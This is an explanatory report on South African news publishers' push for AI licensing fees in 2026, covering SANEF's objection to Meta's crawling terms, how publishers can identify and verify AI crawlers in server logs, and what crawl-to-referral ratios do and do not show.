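# South African publishers' demand for licensing fees from AI companies

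## What was demanded in November 2026, and by whom

AI companies such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta gather text from public websites, including news sites, partly to train their models and partly to answer users' questions. Publishers in many countries have asked these companies for a licensing fee, which is a payment for permission to copy or use published work. Some publishers have signed agreements and others have gone to court. In South Africa, the request grew out of an older dispute over what Google and Facebook owe the press for news that circulates on their services.

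Two articles in November 2026 renewed attention to the South African demand. In *Sanef warns Meta could use SA news to train AI*, published in the daily newspaper The Citizen on 9 November, Patel (2026) reported that the South African National Editors' Forum (SANEF), which represents editors and senior journalists, had objected to new commercial terms from Meta. On 16 November, TechCentral's *Before SA publishers can price AI, they need to see it* (2026) presented the argument of a company, HoneyLog, that a fair AI licensing deal depends on records of what AI programs take from a publisher's site.

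By early December, no joint letter from South African publishers to the AI companies had surfaced, and neither had a figure for a fee. An editors' body had objected to unpaid use by one company, and a supplier of measurement software had argued about how publishers should prepare to charge. SANEF had made the claim underlying both in March 2024, to the Competition Commission's Media and Digital Platforms Market Inquiry (the Inquiry), whose final report appeared on 13 November 2025. SANEF asked the Commission to consider getting the large technology companies to pay fair compensation for South African news, in proportion to the value they derive from it, but named no amount. It also asked for access to data that publishers could use to earn money from their work.

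### Crawlers, logs and referrals

An AI crawler is a program that automatically fetches web pages for an AI company. In September, the South African news site Daily Maverick (2026) reported that news publishers must either let these crawlers in or risk losing visibility online. It listed OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and ByteDance among the companies that use them.

AI companies fetch web pages for three purposes, and the purpose matters to any argument about payment. A training crawl collects text for training a model. Software adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts such text well, and the model can then use what it learned without contacting the publisher's site again. A search crawl builds an index that an AI service later searches for sources. A user-triggered fetch retrieves pages to answer a question someone has just asked. For example, when someone in Durban asks a chatbot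 why her water is off, the service searches its index, fetches two local news stories, and writes a short answer with links to both. She may follow a link, or she may learn enough from the answer that she doesn't visit either site.

If she follows the link, the publisher receives a referral, a visit by a person who came through a link on another service. Both events appear in the publisher's server log, which records every request the website's server receives. Each entry typically gives the time, the page, the visitor's network address and the user agent, which is the name the visiting program gives itself and can be false. The log can therefore include both the fetches by AI crawlers and many of the visits that AI services send back. The crawl-to-referral ratio is the number of those fetches divided by the number of those visits over the same period.

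Referrals matter to news sites because advertisers pay when a person loads a page and their advertisement appears, and frequent visitors may eventually subscribe. Crawlers bring in neither advertising nor subscription income. Cloudflare's *Unmasking the crawls with Attribution Business Insights* says the publisher loses the advertising income from a visit and the chance of a lasting relationship with the reader, and also pays for the computing needed to serve the crawler. Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, adds that a crawler might fetch premium content tens of thousands of times for each visitor it returns. This figure is an illustration rather than a measurement of any South African site, and Cloudflare wrote it to introduce a tool for measuring crawlers.

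The newsletter News Machines points out that a publisher's log also records only visits to the publisher's own site. An AI company may fetch an investigation once and then paraphrase it for a million people, but the log will show only one entry. If the company got the text from somebody else's copy, the log will show nothing.

### Who would be paid

Media24, Caxton, Arena Holdings and Independent Media own most of South Africa's well-known newspapers and their websites. Media24 runs the Afrikaans service Netwerk24 and News24, which the Reuters Institute's *South Africa* (2026) describes as the country's largest site. The company began closing print titles in 2024 and has since started selling subscriptions to institutions as well as individuals. Arena publishes the Sunday Times and Business Day, and Independent Media runs the IOL website. Caxton owns The Citizen and many local papers. The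 report of SANEF's warning therefore appeared in a newspaper whose owner could receive a share of any fee.

Nearly all the publishers are short of money. *Newspaper group Caxton deploys AI copy editors* (McLeod, 2026) reported that Caxton had told shareholders its newspaper revenue was still falling and that it was testing AI for copy-editing in its newsrooms. The Mail & Guardian, a weekly with a long record of investigations, said it would cut 12 people from a newsroom of 25 permanent staff, according to a Reuters Institute profile. The profile also reports that the industry generally admits advertising alone will not sustain journalism. Several of the publishers that want AI companies to pay them are also customers for AI. The profile describes newsrooms as keen on the technology, and News24 has a head of AI strategy and an AI assistant for its journalists.

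Small publishers far outnumber the large groups. They include community papers, independent local sites and titles in isiZulu, isiXhosa and other African languages, and grants matter a great deal to them. The Association of Independent Publishers, which represents many such titles, set up a fund with Google of R114 million over three years, according to an earlier edition of the Reuters Institute's *South Africa* profile. By June 2026 a first R10.7 million had reached 23 digital projects, an average of about R465,000 each. Small publishers' readers are also harder to count. The Reuters Institute surveys English-speaking internet users, who are richer, younger and more urban than the population, so its figures are of little use for estimating who reads a weekly in isiXhosa. An AI company that bought licences only from the national brands, whose audiences are well measured, would miss much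 of the local reporting. Interest in local news was 60% in South Africa, the highest of any country in the institute's 2025 survey.

SANEF's members run newsrooms, but as editors they do not own the articles. The companies that own them would have to sign any licence. SANEF has often spoken alongside other organisations. The Press Council of South Africa's *Media partners present joint submission to Media and Digital Platforms Market Inquiry* lists nine partners in an April 2025 submission, including the Association of Independent Publishers, the Forum of Community Journalists and the campaign group Media Monitoring Africa. The coalition represents the small and community press, but the Press Council does not name any of the four large groups as partners.

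### SANEF and Meta's commercial terms

SANEF's warning concerned Meta's Commercial Terms, which any organisation accepts when it uses Meta's products for business. In October 2026, Meta proposed adding a right to crawl to these terms. *Meta Commercial Terms allow AI crawling from Oct 30* (Kubicki, 2026) reported that the change would apply to advertisers and to anyone who manages a Facebook Page, an Instagram account or a WhatsApp channel for a business. It would therefore cover a newspaper that had never bought an advertisement from Meta and only posted its headlines on Facebook.

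The News/Media Alliance, an American trade body, published the fullest reading of the wording in *An Open Letter to Mark Zuckerberg* (2026), dated 22 October. Under section 1, Meta could send crawlers to any domain "associated with your products or services", store what they found, and return for updates. It could create "test credentials" to do so, which might mean registering its own accounts to pass a registration wall; Meta declined to say whether it would also use them on paywalls. Continued use of a business account counted as consent, and a publisher that objected had to stop using Meta's products for business. Another clause made the publisher liable for third-party claims over Meta's use of the material. This is a problem for news sites, which commonly run agency reports and freelance photographs that they have no right to license to others.

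*Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (Tameez, 2026) reports that Meta changed the terms repeatedly before SANEF's warning appeared. Nieman Lab, a Harvard-based publication on the news business, first reported the clause on 15 October. Meta then planned to apply it from 30 October. On 16 October Meta deleted the word "train" from the list of permitted uses and limited use of the crawled material to "advertising and business products". On 23 October it postponed the start to 20 November, and on 28 October it promised to consult publishers first. Courts in Norway and Brazil issued preliminary orders against the terms after media organisations sued, and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority opened an investigation into whether Meta was abusing a dominant position. On 5 November Meta withdrew the text and paused the change indefinitely.

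SANEF's warning, that Meta could use South African journalism to train AI without paying for it, therefore reached readers of The Citizen four days after the pause and more than three weeks after Meta had deleted the word "train". Two facts suggest the editors' objection was still relevant.

The revised wording removed an express permission to train models but did not prohibit training. Meta could still use the material to "develop, improve, research, and maintain" its business products, a category left undefined. The News/Media Alliance quoted the law professor James Grimmelmann, who called the phrase "still broad enough to drive a truck through". Meta sells AI agents to businesses, and developing such an agent may well involve training a model.

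Meta's pause left its existing advertising contract in force. According to Kubicki, the Commercial Terms of March 2024 contain no crawling clause, but the separate advertising terms of August 2025 allow Meta to crawl advertisers' domains. Southern (2026), in *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*, added on 10 November that this permission extends to training. Southern (2026) had explained in *Meta's New Terms Expand Crawling Rights Beyond Advertisers* that the October draft would have made all business users grant the permission that advertisers had already granted. A South African publisher that pays Facebook to promote its stories or subscriptions was therefore already under terms of the kind SANEF feared, and the pause did not change that. A small paper with only a free Page was not under such terms, so the pause gave it a reprieve.

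Meta said that the draft's crawling terms "only applied to our ads and business products" and were "not about scraping news sites". The News/Media Alliance replied that if Meta did not mean to scrape news sites, it could say so in the contract. Meta also said that publishers could still refuse its crawlers through robots.txt, a public file in which a website states which crawlers may fetch which pages. The Alliance answered that Meta had not written any promise to obey the file into the terms, and that a publisher generally has to admit Meta's advertising crawler if its own advertisements are to work. The terms did not limit what Meta could do with the pages this crawler collected. By the Alliance's account, Meta also maintained that the update changed nothing, which has some truth for advertisers but not for anyone else. Meta's spokespeople addressed publishers and "stakeholders" in general,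 and no answer to SANEF in particular had emerged by early December.

### HoneyLog's case for log data

Whereas SANEF objected to a permission, HoneyLog focuses on measuring how much AI companies take. According to TechCentral's summary, it argues that a fair licensing deal depends on server-log data showing what AI crawlers collect. The article mentions this alongside the R688 million that Google committed to South African media after the Inquiry. The reasoning is that a publisher that does not know how often an AI company visits, or which pages it wants, has to accept that company's estimate of what the content is worth.

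A plugin named Honeylog for WordPress, the widely used website-publishing software, does what HoneyLog's argument calls for. It logs each request for a public page in a file on the publisher's own server and sends the accumulated records to Honeylog every minute, in batches of up to 100. The shared name and purpose make it very likely that the plugin and the argument come from the same company. TechCentral ran the article under the byline "Editor" instead of a reporter's name, which is consistent with HoneyLog having supplied or paid for it but does not prove either. In any case, the argument comes from a supplier with an interest in its conclusion, and no South African publisher is on record as having adopted it.

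The plugin can also undercount crawlers, possibly by a lot, if a publisher installs the ordinary version behind a cache, a store of ready-made copies that sits in front of the main server. Large sites often answer requests this way. According to the plugin's documentation, its code never runs when the cache answers a request on WordPress VIP, a hosting service for large publishers, and Honeylog directs those customers to a separate tool.

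The PPA, a trade association for British publishers, supports part of HoneyLog's claim, though without such a product in mind. It advises members that monitoring automated traffic is basic good practice, whether they negotiate directly with AI companies or charge crawlers automatically through third-party software. But it also tells them to insist on knowing what a payment is for, since a company might pay for the crawl, for the use of the material, or for its appearance in an answer. Logs measure crawling, while SANEF's 2024 request concerned value to the platform, which is much closer to use. A publisher with perfect logs could therefore still lack the number on which SANEF's version of a fair price depends, because only the AI company knows how often its service relied on an article.

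By early December, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft had given no direct public reply to the South African demand, unsurprisingly, since nobody had publicly addressed one to them by name. Google's R688 million is a media support package agreed in the context of the Inquiry, not a licensing fee for AI. The nearest thing to a company's answer in South Africa dates from 2021, when several publishers took Google and Meta to the Competition Commission. *Facebook defends itself over criticism from South African publishers* (McLeod, 2021) reported Meta's response that it provided "substantial value" to news publishers. That claim was at least arguable for a social network full of links to articles. Whether an AI service can make the same claim depends heavily on how many of its users visit the publisher's page.

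## Identifying AI crawlers in a server log

To show that AI companies take much and return little, a publisher has to count what their crawlers take. Published statistics on automated traffic are a poor substitute. MyBroadband's *South Africa unique on the Internet in a surprising way* (2026) reported Cloudflare data from early June in which bots made 57.3% of web requests worldwide but only 34.5% in South Africa. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said the figures included all automated behaviour, so they mix AI crawlers with ordinary search engines and programs that test stolen passwords.

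The South African bot share may describe requests coming from South Africa rather than visits to South African websites. Singapore, Ireland and the Netherlands, which host many data centres, had some of the highest bot shares in the same data, which suggests that Cloudflare assigns each request to the country it comes from. If so, a Google crawler's visit to a Johannesburg newspaper's website would usually count as American traffic, because Google says its crawlers work mainly from addresses in the United States.

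In September, Benjamin (2026) reported in *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* that visits from AI bots had risen by more than 60% in a year, according to the data company 51Degrees. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* that DataDome, which sells protection against bots, had traced about half of AI bot traffic to Meta. Neither figure is specific to news or to South Africa, so a publisher has to read its own server log to learn what crawlers take from its site.

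### One line of a log

This invented entry records a visit by GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, in a layout that many web servers use:

```
203.0.113.24 - - [12/Nov/2026:03:14:07 +0200] "GET /news/durban-water-outage HTTP/1.1" 200 48213 "-" "Mozilla/5.0 AppleWebKit/537.36 (KHTML, like Gecko); compatible; GPTBot/1.4"
```

The entry begins with the network address of the computer that made the request, in this case one from a block reserved for examples. The two hyphens mean that login details are missing, as they nearly always are. The next field is the time, 03:14 in South Africa, which is two hours ahead of universal time. "GET" is a request to download something, and the text after it is the page's location on the site.

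The number 200 is the status code, which shows the result of the request, and it means success. A 404 means the page does not exist, a 403 means the server refused the request, and a 301 means the page has moved. A 304 means the page has not changed since the visitor last fetched it, so the server sends no new copy.

The server sent 48,213 bytes. This figure can help determine whether the crawler received the full article, which the status code alone cannot, because a site with a paywall may return 200 but send only the headline and two paragraphs. If the full article normally takes up 48,000 bytes and the crawler received 9,000, it probably got the teaser.

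If the visitor had followed a link, the log would show the page containing it in place of the hyphen in quotation marks. The user agent, which comes last, begins with "Mozilla", as do those of nearly all browsers and many crawlers, so only "GPTBot" identifies this visitor. The real string also ends with a link to OpenAI's page about the crawler.

### From raw entries to a count

The publisher's own server log may be incomplete. On many large sites, a content delivery network, a set of caches around the world, answers some requests itself, so the publisher's server never logs them. For this reason, Microsoft takes the bot counts in its analytics product Clarity from the delivery networks' logs. A publisher should collect both logs and count requests that appear in both only once. It should also check which IP address its server recorded. For a request that came through the network, this may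 be the network's address instead of the crawler's, so the publisher could not verify the crawler from that entry.

The publisher then searches the user agents for the names of AI crawlers. OpenAI and Anthropic both document a separate program for each of the three purposes. The Perplexity names below come from Cloudflare's *Bot reference*, and the Google names come from Google's own lists.

| Company | Training crawl | Search crawl | User-triggered fetch |
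|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User |
| Perplexity | none listed | PerplexityBot | Perplexity-User |
| Google | no separate name | Googlebot, shared with ordinary search | Google-Agent, among others |

A search for these names alone would miss many crawlers. Lucky Gunasekara, co-founder of the AI search company Miso.AI, estimated that there are about 75 AI bots, according to McMahon's *Publishers Tackle AI Scraping*. Names also change. In July 2026, Google renamed the program that fetches pages for its research tool NotebookLM, according to Google's *Changelog*. A company's name in the user agent does not always mean that the bot is collecting journalism. OpenAI's OAI-AdsBot, for example, only checks pages that advertisers have submitted for ads on ChatGPT.

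Anyone can put "GPTBot" in a request, so the next step is to verify the sender. OpenAI and Anthropic publish the addresses their crawlers use, and the publisher checks whether the address in the log is among them. PPC Land, a digital marketing trade publication, found 21 blocks of addresses in OpenAI's GPTBot file in August 2026, most of them in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Anyone can rent a server in Azure, so an Azure address outside those blocks is no evidence that OpenAI sent the request.

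Google publishes address lists too, and it describes a check that uses the domain name system, the internet's directory of names and addresses. Suppose a visitor calling itself Googlebot came from 66.249.66.1. The publisher looks up the name registered for that address (a reverse lookup), gets crawl-66-249-66-1.googlebot.com, and confirms that the name ends in a domain Google uses. It then looks up the address registered for that name (a forward lookup) and gets 66.249.66.1 again, so the visitor is genuine.

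The forward lookup is essential because an impostor can fake the reverse lookup. As Centinel Analytica's *Is that request really Googlebot?* explains, the owner of an address can make its reverse record show any name, including one of Google's, but only Google can make a googlebot.com name resolve to that address.

Some of Google's programs have begun to use a newer method, Web Bot Auth, which Google still describes as experimental. The program attaches a cryptographic signature to its request, and the website checks the signature against a key published by the program's operator. If more companies adopt the method, publishers will depend less on address lists, which can go out of date.

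Many verified requests are still not for articles. The clearest published example is Newswire's *What AI bots did on a New Zealand news site* (2026), which covers 12,396 requests from AI crawlers over 11 days in September. No South African news site appears to have published anything as detailed. Apple's crawler, Applebot, made 3,397 of those requests, but 78% of them (about 2,650, or a fifth of the whole log) were for files such as news feeds, the site map and robots.txt rather than articles. A publisher that wants to charge for journalism should exclude requests for such files from its count, along with errors, redirects and 304 responses.

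A log analysis should also count distinct articles, because large request totals can reflect very different uses of a site. Amazon's crawler made 1,642 requests to 1,444 addresses on Newswire's site, whereas ChatGPT-User requested a single page, on tsunami warnings, 424 times.

### What the purpose labels can hide

The last step sorts the remaining fetches into training crawls, search crawls and user-triggered fetches. Cloudflare (2026) uses nearly the same categories, which it calls Training, Search and Agent. Verification generally confirms the company but not the purpose, so this step relies on the name that the company chose to send. TrustMyIP, which offers tools for checking addresses, found that some address blocks appear in OpenAI's lists for both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot. At Newswire, ClaudeBot made 171 of its 186 requests from the same address that Claude-User used.

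Even an accurate crawler name in a server log may not show every use of a page. OpenAI says that if a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, it may use the results of one crawl for both training and search. The log would then show one entry under one name, even if OpenAI used the page for both purposes. The name is a more reliable guide to use if the publisher blocks one of the two crawlers and OpenAI follows its stated policy.

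A user-triggered fetch does not always mean that someone has just asked a question. ChatGPT-User returned to Newswire's tsunami page about every half hour, day and night, and every request passed verification. OpenAI states in its documentation that ChatGPT-User visits pages when users ask questions and does not crawl the web automatically. Newswire explains the pattern as a scheduled check that somebody had set up in ChatGPT. That seems likely, and it would be consistent with OpenAI's description, since a person set up the task. If so, the 424 fetches probably reflect one standing request rather than 424 separate readers.

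ClaudeBot, Anthropic's training crawler, fetched 50 of the 70 articles that Newswire published from 20 September, half of them within about four hours of publication. A publisher therefore cannot assume that training crawlers fetch only its archive. Speed alone does not show that Anthropic used the articles for anything except training, as a company may want fresh text for that purpose.

### Why ordinary analytics miss most crawlers

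The audience software that publishers already have, such as Google Analytics, relies on a short script in each page. When a person opens the page, the browser runs the script, which sends a small report called a beacon to the analytics company. A program that only downloads the page never runs the script, so it sends no beacon and appears only in the server log.

*Which Bots Show Up in Your Analytics?*, a post by findutils on the programmers' site DEV Community, describes a small test that compared the two records. The test site was a single page on the author's own computer. On 20 November 2026, the author sent it ten kinds of automated visitor, three times each. Four carried the user agents of GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot, ChatGPT-User and PerplexityBot, and a fifth was curl, a common program for downloading pages, which identified itself by name. These five made 15 requests and triggered no beacons.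 The visitors that operated a real browser all triggered beacons, and two of them looked like people.

The author sent the requests under AI names with curl and a similar Python tool, neither of which runs scripts under any name, so the result for those requests was close to certain before the test began. The test shows how analytics treat a visitor that does not run scripts, but, as the author acknowledges, it cannot establish that OpenAI's or Perplexity's real crawlers run no scripts.

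Evidence from real crawlers supports the same conclusion, though it too is thin. adwait12345 connected a home-made logging tool to a new site with 10 to 20 visitors a week and recorded 1,011 AI crawler requests, none of which appeared in Google Analytics (*1,011 AI crawler requests. Google Analytics saw zero*). Clickport, which sells analytics software that competes with Google's, states in *Which AI Bots Are Reading Your Website?* that AI bots do not run JavaScript, the language of these scripts, based on logs from a selection of its customers' sites.

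Analytics can also count machines as people. Google Analytics removes the bots it recognises without showing how many, according to Clickport's *Is My Website Traffic Real or Bots?* (2026). In March 2026 Clickport sent 1,000 automated sessions to a test site, and Google Analytics counted all 1,000 as visitors. Clickport's own product blocked 800. This was one test on one site by a competitor, but it suggests that a publisher's reader numbers may include some AI agents.

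### Errors in both directions

Impostors inflate counts based on user agents. Newswire logged 2,557 requests with the Claude-User user agent, of which 184 (about 7%) came from outside Anthropic's network. Some may have come from scrapers using a trusted name to gain access. Others could be genuine, such as requests from an Anthropic program running on a customer's own computer. A publisher should therefore describe these requests as unverified rather than fake, and leave them out of any claim against Anthropic.

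Several other errors make the count too low. For example, the log doesn't show when an AI company uses a copy it already holds. In the same 11 days, ChatGPT sent 18 visits to an interactive globe on Newswire's site, but the log contained no AI crawler request for that page. ChatGPT must have had the link from an earlier crawl or a search index.

Undeclared crawlers also lower the count. McMahon reports that DataDome's co-founder, Benjamin Barrier, warned that some bots imitate human browsing and rotate through thousands of IP addresses to get past paywalls. A search for AI names will miss a crawler that uses an ordinary browser's user agent. Checking IP addresses will not help, because that only verifies requests that name a known crawler.

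AI agents that operate a real browser for a user are even harder to recognise. *FP-Agent* (2026) tested whether a website could tell seven of them from people. Cloudflare's bot detection caught one, while the study's own method caught all seven by their typing, scrolling and mouse movements. An ordinary server log doesn't record these, so a publisher would need extra software on its pages. Some agents identify themselves. Google gave its hosted agents the name Google-Agent in March 2026, and Anthropic documents a separate name, Claude-Agent, for the browsers it hosts.

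Finally, an AI company can get articles from someone else. McMahon reports that Perplexity used other firms' crawlers as well as its own, and that it had changed its agreements with those firms so that their crawlers would respect robots.txt. Visits by those crawlers would appear in a publisher's log under another company's name, if under any recognisable name. If an AI company buys an archive of articles, the purchase does not appear in the publisher's log.

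A careful publisher can remove most impostors from its count of crawler requests, but it cannot use its own log to estimate how many fetches the count misses. The verified count is therefore best treated as a minimum for what the named companies fetched directly.

### Googlebot and other shared crawlers

Googlebot, Google's ordinary search crawler, is easy to verify, but a publisher cannot tell from the log how Google uses each page it fetches. Google lists a single crawler for Google Search and all its features, so one fetch of an article can both put it in the ordinary results and supply an AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google shows above those results.

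Google offers publishers a control called Google-Extended. According to PPC Land, it governs whether Google may use a site's pages to train future Gemini models and to find sources for answers in the Gemini app. Publishers can name Google-Extended in robots.txt, but no crawler visits under that name. Google fetches the pages with its existing crawlers, so a publisher cannot count those uses from its server log.

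Newswire's log shows how a count of AI crawlers can miss much of Google's activity. The only Google crawler it listed was GoogleOther, a general-purpose program that made 118 requests. Newswire concluded that Gemini appeared to draw on the index that Googlebot builds. Leaving Googlebot out of an AI count makes Google seem to take almost nothing, but including it makes ordinary search traffic, which publishers generally want, part of the complaint. The fairest approach is to report Googlebot separately.

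Apple and Microsoft raise the same difficulty, since Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* says that Applebot and BingBot also combine search with training. Classifying these crawlers differently can change a headline figure considerably. Newswire reported that training crawlers made 16% of AI requests, and its figures add up only if Applebot counts as a search crawler. Counting it as a training crawler would raise the share to 43%. Removing Applebot would shrink the log from 12,396 requests to 8,999.

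Fetch counts also understate how much use companies that keep an index get from articles. On the sites that Clickport studied, OpenAI's ChatGPT-User made 10.8 times as many verified visits as Googlebot over 15 days. This does not show that OpenAI got more use out of the articles, because Google can use one stored copy for any number of searches, whereas ChatGPT-User may return to the same page for each new question.

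### An invented month

Suppose a large South African news site finds 1,200,000 requests in one month whose user agents name an AI crawler. The count excludes Googlebot, and the numbers in this example are invented.

| Stage | Requests |
|---|---:|
| User agent names an AI crawler | 1,200,000 |
| Sender passes verification | 960,000 |
| Successful article fetches | 720,000 |
| Training crawls | 400,000 |
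| Search crawls | 120,000 |
| User-triggered fetches | 200,000 |

Verification removes 240,000 requests, and filtering out errors and non-article files removes another 240,000. The last three rows add up to the remaining 720,000 article fetches. If the publisher had given an AI company the original total of 1,200,000, it would have overstated the fetches it could support by two-thirds, and any company with its own logs could have pointed this out.

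The figure of 400,000 training crawls is less certain than the total. OpenAI says it may reuse a search crawl for training where a site allows both crawlers. If every company in the example could do the same, up to 520,000 fetches might have supplied training text. A real site could also have a very different mix of requests. At Newswire, user-triggered fetches made up 44% of requests, and GPTBot made only 36 requests in 11 days.

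For each of the 720,000 fetches, the publisher can prove that its server sent an article to a particular company's computer at a particular time. In most cases it can also show what the company says the crawler is for. But it cannot prove that the company used the article. The company may have discarded it as a duplicate before training, or stored it in an index and never shown it to anyone. Microsoft similarly warns in its own bot reports that a request does not indicate that an AI answer cited or drew on the page. An AI company could accept all 720,000 entries and still say that few of the articles had reached a model or an answer, and the publisher could not refute this from its log.

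## Comparing what AI services take with the readers they send

Suppose AI services sent the same invented news site 6,000 visits in the month their crawlers made those requests. The crawl-to-referral ratio is the number of crawler fetches divided by the number of visits, and the same log can give several quite different ratios.

| Fetches counted | Number | Fetches per referral |
|---|---:|---:|
| All requests that name an AI crawler | 1,200,000 | 200 |
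| Verified article fetches | 720,000 | 120 |
| Search crawls and user-triggered fetches | 320,000 | about 53 |
| User-triggered fetches alone | 200,000 | about 33 |

An AI company could easily challenge the ratio of 200 to 1, because it includes impostors, errors and files that are not articles. The ratio of 120 to 1 is a fair measure of how many articles the companies fetched for each reader they sent. *Explaining crawl-to-referral ratio* (Rijo, 2026) interprets the measure in roughly the same way.

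A company could still object that 400,000 of the 720,000 fetches were training crawls, which produce no links. Publishers would answer that this is their complaint, since a training crawl takes an article without sending a reader back. That is a reason to ask for payment for training, but it doesn't show how often people who get news from an AI service go on to visit the publisher.

User-triggered fetches bear more directly on that question, because a person who could click is usually waiting for the answer. But the 33-to-1 ratio does not mean that one question in 33 led to a visit, because a service may fetch several pages for one question, answer another from its index without fetching anything, or fetch a page on a schedule, as ChatGPT apparently did with Newswire's tsunami warnings.

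### Newswire's ratio, company by company

Newswire is one of the few small publishers to have published both halves of the ratio. Its 12,396 AI requests over 11 days in September 2026 compare with 194 visits from AI assistants, or about 64 requests per visit. It took both counts from a WordPress plugin, Forge AI Bot Log, whose paid version records the visits. Dividing its figures by company gives a much wider range:

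| Company | Requests | Visits | Requests per visit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 2,743 | 5 | 549 |
| OpenAI | 4,090 | 96 | 43 |
| Perplexity | 213 | 16 | 13 |
| Google, without Googlebot | 118 | 67 | 1.8 |
| Apple | 3,397 | none listed | – |
| Amazon | 1,642 | none listed | – |

Apple and Amazon made 41% of the requests. Without them, the overall ratio falls from 64 to 38. Counting only user-triggered fetches lowers it to about 28, close to the invented site's 33.

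Anthropic's ratio is based on five visits, and five more would have halved it. A small site should therefore collect several months of data before it quotes a ratio for a single company.

Google's low ratio is misleading because Newswire left out Googlebot, and the omission can be large. Cloudflare (2025) reported in its review of 2025 that Googlebot made 4.5% of requests for web pages on its network, while all other AI bots together made 4.2%. The count of visits is also incomplete, because a click on a link inside an AI Overview normally looks like any other visit from Google.

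### Ratios from Cloudflare and TollBit

The best-known ratios come from Cloudflare, which can compare crawling and referrals across a very large number of websites. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in these ratios, because alarming ones help to sell its services. Its *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) offers site owners tools to see who is visiting, decide who gets in and charge for access. Customers of its Bot Management service can see their own ratio for each AI company in a dashboard.

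Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* reports that Anthropic crawled 286,000 pages for every reader it referred in January 2025, and 38,000 in July. Two vendors, TechnologyChecker (2026) and SEOmator in its *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026), took later figures from Radar, Cloudflare's public data service.

| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI | Perplexity | Google | Source |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
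| First week of August 2025 | nearly 50,000 | 887 | 118 | – | Cloudflare |
| May 2026 | 11,122 | 857 | – | 5 | TechnologyChecker |
| October 2026 | 484 | above 484 | 4,049 | – | SEOmator |

Anthropic's ratio fell by a factor of 23 between May and October. The fall probably came more from increased referrals than from reduced crawling, because SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026) put ClaudeBot's share of AI bot requests at 12% in both January and September. A year earlier, according to Dataconomy (2025), Anthropic said that it could not confirm Cloudflare's figures and that its new web search feature was sending rapidly growing traffic to websites. OpenAI did not respond to the same request for comment.

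By contrast, Perplexity's ratio rose from 296 in July 2026 to 2,373 in September. PerplexityBot's share of AI bot requests rose from 0.3% to 2.2% over the same period. Both grew seven- or eightfold, so heavier crawling probably explains most of the change.

Published ratios vary widely, even for a single company. *Everyone Is Quoting the Same Number and Getting Different Answers* (Forrester, 2026) lists seven values for Anthropic, ranging from 2,237 to 70,900, all published within about 13 months and attributed to Cloudflare. Two that supposedly described the same month differed by a factor of about 17.

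Radar users can also filter by industry or crawl purpose, and Cloudflare notes that the ratios vary by industry. A South African publisher that quotes a worldwide ratio for all kinds of website could therefore be using a figure far from the one in its own logs.

TollBit, which sells publishers a way to charge AI bots for access, described a more extreme case. The Current reported that AI companies scraped one TollBit client's site 13 million times in a month and sent it 650 visits, or one for every 20,000 scrapes. Google crawled the site 16 million times in the same period and sent tens of millions of visitors. TollBit's chief executive, Toshit Panigrahi, argued that serving bots would bankrupt the publisher before AI companies had sent it 600,000 readers, which would take 12 billion scrapes at that rate. However, the example covers only one client and comes from a company that profits when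 publishers charge for access.

### Readers who arrive without a referrer

A website usually identifies where a reader came from by the referrer, a field in the log entry that gives the page containing the link. If someone taps a link in a phone app, the app may open the article without sending a referrer. The log then shows a hyphen, and analytics software generally counts the visit as "direct", as though the reader had typed the address.

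This can change a company's ratio even if its behaviour stays the same. SEOmator connects Anthropic's drop below OpenAI in October with the loss of referrers from ChatGPT's links. OpenAI could have sent as many readers as before while Cloudflare counted fewer. If apps hid another 6,000 visits to the invented site, the true ratio for verified article fetches would be 60 to 1 instead of 120 to 1.

A publisher can trace some of these visits to an AI service if the service adds a tag with its name to the link, because the tag appears in the address that the reader's browser requests. The publisher cannot do this when someone reads about an investigation in a chatbot's answer and types in the newspaper's address the next day.

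Hidden visits make the ratio too high, while crawlers that the publisher fails to identify make it too low. The publisher cannot measure either error from its log, so even a careful estimate could be wrong in either direction.

### What the South African figures measure

By early December, no South African publisher appeared to have published crawl and referral counts from its own logs. HoneyLog's argument in TechCentral depends on this kind of data.

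The best local figures come from the Competition Commission. According to Davis's *'Extraction without compensation'*, the Commission found that the leading AI chatbots sent slightly fewer than two million visits to 222 South African news sites in the first five months of 2025. People visited chatbots 256 million times in the same period, so the referrals amounted to about 0.8% of chatbot visits.

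That percentage compares referrals with all uses of a chatbot, including homework, recipes and computer code, rather than with crawls. Most of those uses would never have led to a news site. If 5% of the visits had involved a question about news, that would be 12.8 million visits, and two million referrals would equal nearly 16% of them. The real share of news questions is unknown, so the Commission's figures don't measure how often people click through when a chatbot tells them the news. Calculating a crawl-to-referral ratio would require the number of pages that AI crawlers fetched from the same 222 sites in those five months.

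Two million referrals to 222 sites over five months is an average of about 1,800 per site per month, and the large sites probably received most of them. A site funded by advertising could not cover its costs from that traffic alone.

The figure is also becoming outdated. The analytics company Chartbeat found that page views from ChatGPT referrals more than tripled across its clients' sites worldwide between December 2024 and December 2025, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). Chatbots still accounted for less than 1% of those publishers' page views.

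South African sites may gain less than others from this growth. According to the Inquiry's final report, quoted in Bird's *Five key takeaways from the Competition Commission report into Big Tech*, AI companies had signed content deals with a handful of global media groups. The Inquiry thought it very likely that the companies' chatbots would favour those groups' articles.

### Whether AI caused the fall in page views

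Davis also reports that leading South African news sites lost an average of about a fifth of their daily page views between May 2025 and May 2026. The figure comes from *The Protocol Gap: South Africa*, a study mainly about which crawlers news sites block. The study does not establish that AI caused the loss. At its launch, Michael Markovitz, who directs one of the organisations behind it, said traffic had "pretty much fallen off a cliff" as AI summaries became more prominent. The timing he describes is consistent with AI causing the fall, but other changes that year could also have caused it.

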